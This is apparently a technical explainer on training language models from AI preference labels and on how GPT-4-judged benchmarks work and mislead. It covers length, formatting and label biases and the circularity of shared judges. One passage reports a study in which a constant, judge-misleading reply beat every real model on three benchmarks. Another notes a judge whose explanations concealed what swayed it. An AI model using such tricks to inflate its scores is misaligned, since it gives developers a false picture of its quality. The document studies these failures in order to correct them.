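| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT pulled both models down toward their weaker teachers, while DPO slightly improved them with the same chosen answers.

A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B normally put about 6 bold section headings in an answer. After SFT on answers with 3 headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with 3 headings beat one with 2, it used 81. SFT taught the model to use about as many headings as the examples did, while DPO taught it that more headings were better. The danger of preference training is that it can push a trait too far, as it did here when the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

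Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simple classifier. The perfect classifier and the two teachers can be represented as arrows of the same length. If the better teacher's arrow has a component of 0.5 in the perfect direction and the weaker teacher's has 0.3, subtracting the second from the first leaves +0.2 in that direction, even if the model being trained already has 0.8. The subtraction also leaves some of the teachers' mistakes. Training still helps unless these reinforce the model's own mistakes too strongly, which is unlikely when the arrows have many dimensions.

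The closest test of SFT against preference training with the same teachers used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already been through SFT. The teachers were Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than the model being trained, and stronger teachers helped more. DPO helped with every teacher, and DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones worked better than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers.

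The two experiments started at different points, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from strong answers, including some by GPT-4o, so it had less to gain from more copying. Geng and colleagues also tried several weaker models for the rejected answers and reported the best DPO result for each teacher, which gave DPO some advantage. Most of their benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so a judge's preferences affected the scores less than in AlpacaEval. Together, the experiments suggest copying a strong teacher first, then training on preferences when copying stops helping.

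Olmo 3 describes a reasoning model that had reached that point. Further SFT on answers by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. DPO improved it, using pairs with an answer by Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and an answer by the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one.

### Whether the pairs need a labeler

The Olmo 3 pairs and the best pairs for Tülu needed no AI labeler, because the larger model's answer was always used as the preferred one. For Tülu, Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised it to 63.0. When GPT-4o labeled the Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them, and training on those labels raised the average to 62.9.

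However, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that labels from a judge model did much better. They took a preference dataset with answers from many models, ranked by an AI labeler, and replaced the answers with ones from just two models, one larger and one smaller. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on the replacement pairs lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several choices of the two models. The original pairs also did better when used to train six other models.

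The problem is that two models differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses headings in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. A reader who looked only at the headings could then guess the label correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers have headings, headings alone predict the label 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the new pairs follow the same pattern. When the answers come from many models, an answer with headings is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Curci and colleagues found that adding more models helped somewhat even without a labeler.

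It isn't clear why the size rule matched AI labels in one study and failed in the other, though Geng and colleagues confirmed their result with a second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. A developer can test the size rule first because it is cheaper, but a labeler with a varied pool of answers is the safer choice. The Olmo 3 team used both kinds of pair for its ordinary chat model and found that each helped.

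### A teacher that scores the policy's own writing

SFT on a teacher's answers also trains the policy only to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it hasn't been trained to recover. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes methods that address this mismatch. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes the answer and the teacher scores each token.

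| Method | Who writes the answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | Teacher | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning from AI labels | Policy | One score per answer |
| On-policy distillation | Policy | Every token |

The teacher doesn't need to write a critique or pick a winner. It reads the policy's answer, and the developer records the probability it gives to each token. The score for token $a_t$, given the prompt and the answer so far, $s_t$, is

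$$A_t = \log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ is the policy. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the policy gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. On average, these scores push down the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the teacher. The teacher thus takes the SFT model's place in the RLHF penalty, and there is no separate reward.

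In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a small Qwen model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The correct answer is zero, because the ice melts. A larger Qwen model gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the final answer, which follows from the earlier text. A single score for the whole answer couldn't have shown where the mistake began.

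This detailed feedback can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation, starting from the same model, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. AIME problems have checkable answers, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy distillation beats AI preference labels for chat.

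Thinking Machines Lab's own experiment is closer to chat. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 85% to 79%. The lab then used on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which brought the instruction-following score back to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%.

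The method spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, and Lambert adds DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lambert also writes that separate groups at large laboratories train specialist teachers, for example in mathematics or programming, and then distill them all into one model.

On-policy distillation has limits of its own:

- **Access.** The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, which a service that returns only finished answers doesn't provide. The standard method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so it works best within one model family. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends it to teachers from other families.
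- **Starting point.** The teacher can only score what the policy writes, the same limit that labels face in the simulation with 100 answers. Thinking Machines Lab therefore usually begins with SFT, which can teach the policy things it would never have written by itself.
- **Choice of teacher.** *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a higher benchmark score isn't enough. The teacher and policy must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities that the policy hasn't already met in training.
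- **Reliability.** Thinking Machines Lab calls the score "unhackable", because the policy can do well only by writing what the teacher considers likely. But the teacher may judge poorly when the policy's text is unlike its own. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that developers must check the scores on text that the policy wrote.

The most advanced models have no stronger model to learn from. Such a model can label its own answers, which improved helpfulness in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Developers can also give the teacher extra information. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, did this for its model Composer 2.5. A judge model looks for common bugs in the policy's work and inserts a hint where it finds one. The policy can then serve as its own teacher, because it continues better with the hint than without it, and training teaches it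 to do as well without the hint.

### Choosing a method

The choice between ranking answers and copying a stronger model's answers depends on how much stronger the available model is, what access the developer has to it, and whether they want to imitate it.

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| The teacher is much stronger and returns only text | SFT on its answers |
| The teacher is stronger, its token probabilities are available and it uses the same tokens | A short round of SFT, then on-policy distillation |
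| More copying no longer helps | Preference pairs from several models, with AI labels |
| No stronger teacher exists | AI labels or rubric scores on the policy's own fresh answers |
| The policy should behave differently from the teacher | AI labels based on written principles |

The last case can override the others. A model trained to copy a teacher's answers learns the teacher's abilities and also its habits, including its tone and the way it refuses requests. An AI labeler, however, can follow the developer's instructions and prefer an answer that it would not have written itself.

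To find out whether AI labels helped, a developer should also train a policy with SFT on the labeler's own answers to the same prompts. If that policy does as well as the RLAIF policy, the labels gave no benefit over copying those answers.

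## How GPT-4-judged benchmarks work and where they mislead

To choose between two training methods, developers need to know which one produces the better model. Asking people takes time, so since 2023 developers have mostly used benchmarks scored by a language model. For the first two years, that judge was usually a version of GPT-4.

### How three benchmarks produce a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average over all 160 answers. In June 2023, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a base model with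 no chat training, scored 2.61.

AlpacaEval, which Sharma and colleagues used, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model instead of grading it. Its 805 instructions resemble requests that people had sent to a public demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, is both baseline and judge. It sees the two answers in random order, and the benchmark records the probability it gives to the tested model's answer. The score is the average:

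$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805} \sum_{x} P(\text{judge prefers the tested model's answer to instruction } x)$$

The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself. A score of 20% means that the judge usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the model's, not that most of the model's answers were bad.

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each one for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expert knowledge. They then drew 500 prompts, two from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

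The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from the baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, so each model gets 1,000 judgments. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these into a win rate against the baseline, and resampling the judgments many times gives a confidence interval.

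### The case for trusting the scores

Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from this study, and it leaves ties out. These are the figures for first-turn answers:

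| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

Either way, GPT-4 predicted a person's vote about as well as another person did, which is the most we could expect of a judge on these questions. But leaving out ties removes 36% of the comparisons, and going by the figures, GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of those. At least one of the two saw no clear winner in each of these pairs, and a small improvement in a model will mostly produce pairs like that. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very different ones.

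When people's votes differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. GPT-4's judgments may have included points they had missed, or a fluent explanation may be persuasive whether or not it is right.

The other main argument for the benchmarks is that they rank models much as people do. This is usually measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's, and Li and colleagues found 0.93 for Arena-Hard across 20 models. A run cost $10 to $20 per model at 2024 prices. A new model could wait weeks or months for enough votes on Chatbot Arena, so developers who tested a new version every few days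 had no practical alternative to the benchmarks.

### Length bias

A model's AlpacaEval score depends heavily on how much the model writes. Dubois and colleagues tested several models with three prompts: the standard one, one asking the model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and one asking for as much detail as possible. The length-corrected score appears next to each original score.

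| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected score by 41 points, more than the 34-point gap between it and Claude 2.1 under the standard prompt.

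AlpacaEval's developers knew from the start that its judge favored longer answers. They didn't control for length because people in their data favored longer answers too. That was reasonable for a tool that one research group used on its own models. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers had a reason to optimize for its score, and longer answers probably raised that score more than they would have raised human ratings.

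### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term for the model, one for length and one for the instruction. Because the baseline is fixed, its own parameters can be folded into the model's, which leaves

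$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ stands for how hard the instruction is for the baseline, which the researchers estimate from all models together, and $\psi$ for how much that affects this model.

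The regression can estimate $\phi$ because no model is equally long-winded on every instruction. If a model wins mostly where its answer is longer than the baseline's, $\phi$ comes out large. Setting $\Delta_x$ to 0 then removes the length term, since $\tanh(0) = 0$:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{805} \sum_x \sigma\big(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose that on some instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$, so the total is 0.21 and the model has a 55% probability of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the probability is 40%, so the model looked better than GPT-4 Turbo on this instruction only because its answer was longer.

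After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. A small Mistral model trained with DPO, which wrote answers more than twice as long, fell 8 places. Its uncorrected win rate of 34.9% had put it ahead of Claude 3 Opus, at 29.0%. Open models that had been through preference training lost the most, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the bias, knowingly or not. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models an increase of that size could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

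The correction makes assumptions that don't always hold. It assumes length has no merit of its own, so a model loses credit for a useful extra example just as it does for padding. It also needs a model's answers to vary in length relative to the baseline's. If its answers are far longer on every instruction, the $\tanh$ term is always close to 1, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's quality.

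In that case, most of the advantage probably stays in the score, because Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of $\phi$. They added the penalty to stop developers from raising a model's corrected score by truncating its weak answers, which leads the regression to attribute the losses to length. In one test of this trick, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The length correction raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

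The correction is also incomplete. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one, and we can't tell from the figures whether the detailed answers were better or the judge still favored their length.

The regression can control for other features of style in the same way. Li and colleagues added controls for the number of headings, bold phrases and lists to Arena-Hard's scoring. Without style control, telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

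### Why a high correlation doesn't validate a small gain

Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models correctly except that it swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list. It has got 19 comparisons between neighbors wrong, and its rank correlation with the truth is still

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{38 \times 1443} = 0.996$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is how many places each one is off. This is higher than any correlation that the three benchmarks have reported. A list that runs from a weak model with a 2% win rate to GPT-4 Turbo at 50% consists mostly of easy comparisons, and those determine the correlation.

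Correlations with Chatbot Arena look lower when the models are closer in ability. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 0.98 across 38 models, but Li and colleagues measured 0.92 on 20 leading ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports only 0.81 for Arena-Hard across eight top models. These studies differ in date and method, so the narrower range of models may not explain the whole drop.

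Li and colleagues proposed a more useful check called separability, which is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena but separated only 22.6% of pairs, while Arena-Hard separated 87.4%. A rise in MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 8.1 after training is therefore almost no evidence that the model improved.

AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as large as 1.8 points. A gain of 3 points could be due to chance, even with a perfect judge. More instructions would reduce this error but not the judge's bias.

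The important comparison in RLAIF is between a policy before and after preference training. This comparison is unusual because the two versions share a base model and nearly all their knowledge. The main differences are whatever the training changed, and length and formatting are among the easiest things for it to change. Long, well-organized answers may be a fair sign of a capable model on a leaderboard of different models, but preference training can change the length and formatting of one model's answers without changing anything else.

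Optimizing for the benchmark weakens the evidence further. The correlation describes only the models on the leaderboard when it was calculated. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest selects for everything that raises the score, including the judge's mistakes, so the correlation may not hold for those versions.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "model" that returns the same irrelevant text for every question. They wrote the text to mislead the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, without using the benchmarks' own questions. The table compares this model's scores with the best verified results for real models in October 2024.

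| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The MT-Bench figure for the constant reply covers only the first turn. On AlpacaEval, the length correction raised the reply's win rate above the uncorrected 76.9% because the reply was short.

No ordinary model would produce this text by accident, and anyone who read a single answer would see that something was wrong. The result is therefore no reason to dismiss the scores of models whose developers acted in good faith. But it shows that a top score doesn't guarantee that a model is helpful, and that if a leaderboard accepts entries from strangers, someone needs to read them.

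### Style and substance

The MT-Bench study itself gave an early sign that GPT-4's scores might follow style more than knowledge. Training LLaMA-7B on just 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, and training it instead on about 77 times as much text raised the score to 6.00. The two trained models differed much more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the first scored 37.3 and the second 47.1.

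Feuer and colleagues changed the Arena-Hard judge's instructions so that it gave separate preferences on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as an overall one. They then calculated how strongly the score for each criterion correlated with the overall score across a set of models, mostly versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training. Averaged over four judges, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

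Reading these as weights would be a mistake because the judge gave all its preferences in one reply, so its "style" score may just repeat its general impression. Better models also tend to be better at several things at once.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed one thing at a time. They altered all of the highest-scoring model's answers in the same way and had GPT-4o mini judge the results.

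| Change to every answer | Fall in the Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

GPT-4o mini made the style changes, under instructions to leave the facts alone, and the researchers inserted the factual errors by hand. A reader who needed the information would surely prefer a rude correct answer to a polite wrong one. But the sarcastic rewrite changed every sentence and the factual error only one, and a small judge may have missed some of the errors instead of detecting and discounting them. Both problems have the same effect on the score, but a developer would fix them differently. A stronger judge would catch more errors, while a judge that detects errors but discounts them needs different instructions.

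Missed errors were part of the problem in 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 checks on math questions. In at least one of those cases, it could solve the problem when asked directly. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then showing it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3.

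Feuer and colleagues also compared how preference training changed scores on Arena-Hard and on 19 benchmarks with known correct answers. They started with three Llama 3 8B models that had been through SFT on different datasets, and trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
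| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, from 18.0 to 40.8, while its knowledge score fell slightly. The changes in instruction-following scores don't mean much, because each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The losses in knowledge are small but larger than their margins of error, which are about half a point.

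Preference training isn't meant to add knowledge, and tests with fixed answers can't measure clarity or tone, so users might well have preferred the new Magpie model. But the Arena-Hard result alone would not support a claim that the model was more accurate or better at reasoning. Feuer and colleagues found such claims in the abstracts of several papers that relied on this kind of benchmark.

People share some of this taste for style. Across the same eight top models, Chatbot Arena's human votes had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with two collections of tests with known answers, compared with 0.51 and 0.40 for Arena-Hard's scores. The judge appears to agree less with these tests than human voters do, though eight models are too few to be sure.

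### The benchmarks and judges of 2025 and 2026

All these GPT-4 scores are now out of date. The best MT-Bench score was already close to 9 out of 10 by October 2024, which leaves little room to separate good models. The 2024 versions of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, so their win rates should bunch together near 100%. A win rate from 2024 is comparable only with others from the same judge, baseline and benchmark version.

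The benchmarks are still used in other forms. Arena-Hard's developers released a second version in 2025, with new prompts and with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Researchers still report AlpacaEval scores for small models, as the 2025 study of checklists did, and they use the human votes from MT-Bench to test new judges. They have also kept using the underlying method, in which a strong model picks between two answers, beyond these three question sets. The 2026 study of corrected DPO, for example, used Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as judges.

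Stronger judges do not agree with people much more often. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 of the MT-Bench votes. With a simple prompt and ties counted, they agreed with people 58% to 66% of the time, no better than GPT-4's 66% in 2023. People agreed with one another only 63% to 67% of the time on these questions, so the votes may be too noisy to show when a judge is better.

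*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with newer votes from Chatbot Arena, and agreement was lower still. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one 2,298 of 3,400 times, or 68%. In 2023, GPT-4 had reached 87% on Chatbot Arena votes with ties left out. The models on the site have probably become harder to tell apart. The counting method also changed. GPT-4.1 saw each pair only once and called a tie on just 4% of them, while the 2023 figure treated every verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie and left it out.

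### What the bias tests find in newer judges

Soumik also built pairs of answers that differ in one irrelevant respect, so a fair judge should call a tie. In the table, a bias of +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer, −1 means it always chose the other, and 0 means it favored neither. The last two columns show agreement with people on the MT-Bench votes, first with a simple prompt and then with one that combines step-by-step reasoning, a scoring rubric and judging each pair in both orders.

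| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Agreement, simple prompt | Agreement, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Formatting had the largest effect on most judges. Headings and lists can make a text easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

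Length bias now varies in direction between judges, so a correction that suits Llama could make Claude's verdicts worse. But all five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in at least 88% of cases, so they can recognize when extra length is useful. Position bias was close to zero on pairs of identical answers.

A larger test, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), uses human-labeled pairs with real differences in quality. For most of the 12 biases they studied, Zhou, Huang and colleagues added an appealing but irrelevant feature to the worse answer or removed one from the better answer. For the others, they changed only the context, for example by adding a note that most people favored the worse answer. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The changes also made some wrong verdicts correct, so the last column gives the net fall in accuracy,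 calculated from their counts.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Net fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 10.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 21.5 points |
| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 42.4% | 20.0 points |

The strong general models did best, and their net losses suggest that many of their verdicts changed because they were unstable on close pairs. But making the worse answer longer overturned 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, and attractive formatting overturned 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Small models trained specifically as judges were among the most biased.

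Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal these weaknesses, so a developer who compares reward models only by their agreement with people can't tell which is less easily misled by rewriting. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B that were both right on 83% of the unaltered pairs. The rewriting overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

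Judges also react to text that has nothing to do with the answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant remarks to answers or reworded the answers without changing the facts, then had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. Unfavorable cues, such as a label crediting the answer to GPT-2, lowered average scores by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favorable cues raised them by at most 0.24 points.

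A judge's explanation can't be relied on to reveal what biased its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, with one answer in each pair labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. An old date is a fair reason to doubt some factual answers, but the labels also shifted its verdicts on short stories by 16 points. No explanation in any of the experiments, with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned the labels, and the reasons given concerned only clarity and completeness.

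### Which corrections work

The easiest correction is to keep irrelevant information, such as model names, dates and other people's ratings, away from the judge. If the user didn't ask for particular formatting, converting both answers to plain text removes most formatting bias. If they did, the formatting has to stay, but the regression for length and style can adjust the scores afterwards.

Better prompts help some judges. Soumik's combined prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning alone reduced Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large.

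Soumik also tried these prompts on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and the other judges' by 0 to 4 points. Declaring a tie whenever the two orders disagreed lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 points, because one answer in each pair is better, so a tie counts as a mistake. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders, as in labeling, would keep whatever preference remained.

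Combining good judges can also help, though in Li and colleagues' test of Arena-Hard, the choice of judge made far more difference. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Combining Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 0.97.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known biases. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse answer had been rewritten to add appealing features. The share of its correct verdicts that such rewriting overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those pairs. However, the judge trained with the pairs did slightly worse on all four general tests of judging than the one trained without them. The training also covered the same kinds of bias as the test, so the judge may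 be no better protected against kinds left out of the training.

Biases differ so much between judges that a developer should test the one they plan to use. A hundred of the policy's own answers are enough for a first look. The developer can add headings to some, pad others and put a factual error into the rest, then see which change moves the score most.

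## When the judge shares the labeler's preferences

A test is circular when the model that labeled the training pairs also judges the finished policy, because a high score may show only that the policy learned that model's preferences. The test is still circular if another model takes over both jobs, as when Claude replaced GPT-4 in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

### Real gain and shared bias

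We can split the result of such a test into two parts:

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{real gain} + \text{shared bias}$$

Suppose people prefer the new policy's answers 53% of the time, a gain of 3 points over an even split. The labeler favors bulleted lists more than people do, so the policy has learned to use more of them. If the same model is the judge, this bias adds 10 points and the measured win rate is 63%. With a judge that has half the bias, it is 58%. Both judges correctly favor the new policy, but bias accounts for most of the gain they measure.

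The size of the bias depends on how much training changed the policy. Suppose that when only one of two answers has a list, the judge picks the answer with the list 20 points more often than people do. The old policy used lists in 20% of its answers, and the new one uses them in 70%. Only the new policy's answer has a list in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs, and only the old policy's answer has one in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The difference is 50% of pairs, so the bias adds 50% of 20 points, or 10 points, to the new policy's win rate. If training had left the use of lists unchanged, the judge's bias would have canceled out and the test result would have been 53%.

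With several features, the biases add up:

$$\text{shared bias} = \sum_k t_k \, \Delta p_k$$

Here $t_k$ is how much more the judge favors feature $k$ than people do, in points, and $\Delta p_k$ is the change in the share of answers that have the feature. Training tends to raise the share of features that the labeler overrates and lower the share of those it underrates, so most of the terms are positive if the labeler is also the judge. An unrelated judge may have equally strong biases, but some of its terms will be negative and cancel others.

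Formatting is a realistic example of a shared preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4, leading reward models and people all favor lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models can use this bias to rank higher on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. In the equation, whatever people like counts as real gain, so emojis that people like count even if they make an answer no more useful.

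### Starling-7B

Starling-7B, from November 2023, is a well-documented example of this overlap. Zhu and colleagues trained OpenChat 3.5, an open chat model, with a reward model that had learned from GPT-4's rankings in Nectar. GPT-4 was also the judge on MT-Bench, where they reported that Starling outscored every model to date except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test | Who or what decides | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-7B |
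|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 88.5% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | Answer key | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | Human votes | 1077 | 1083 |

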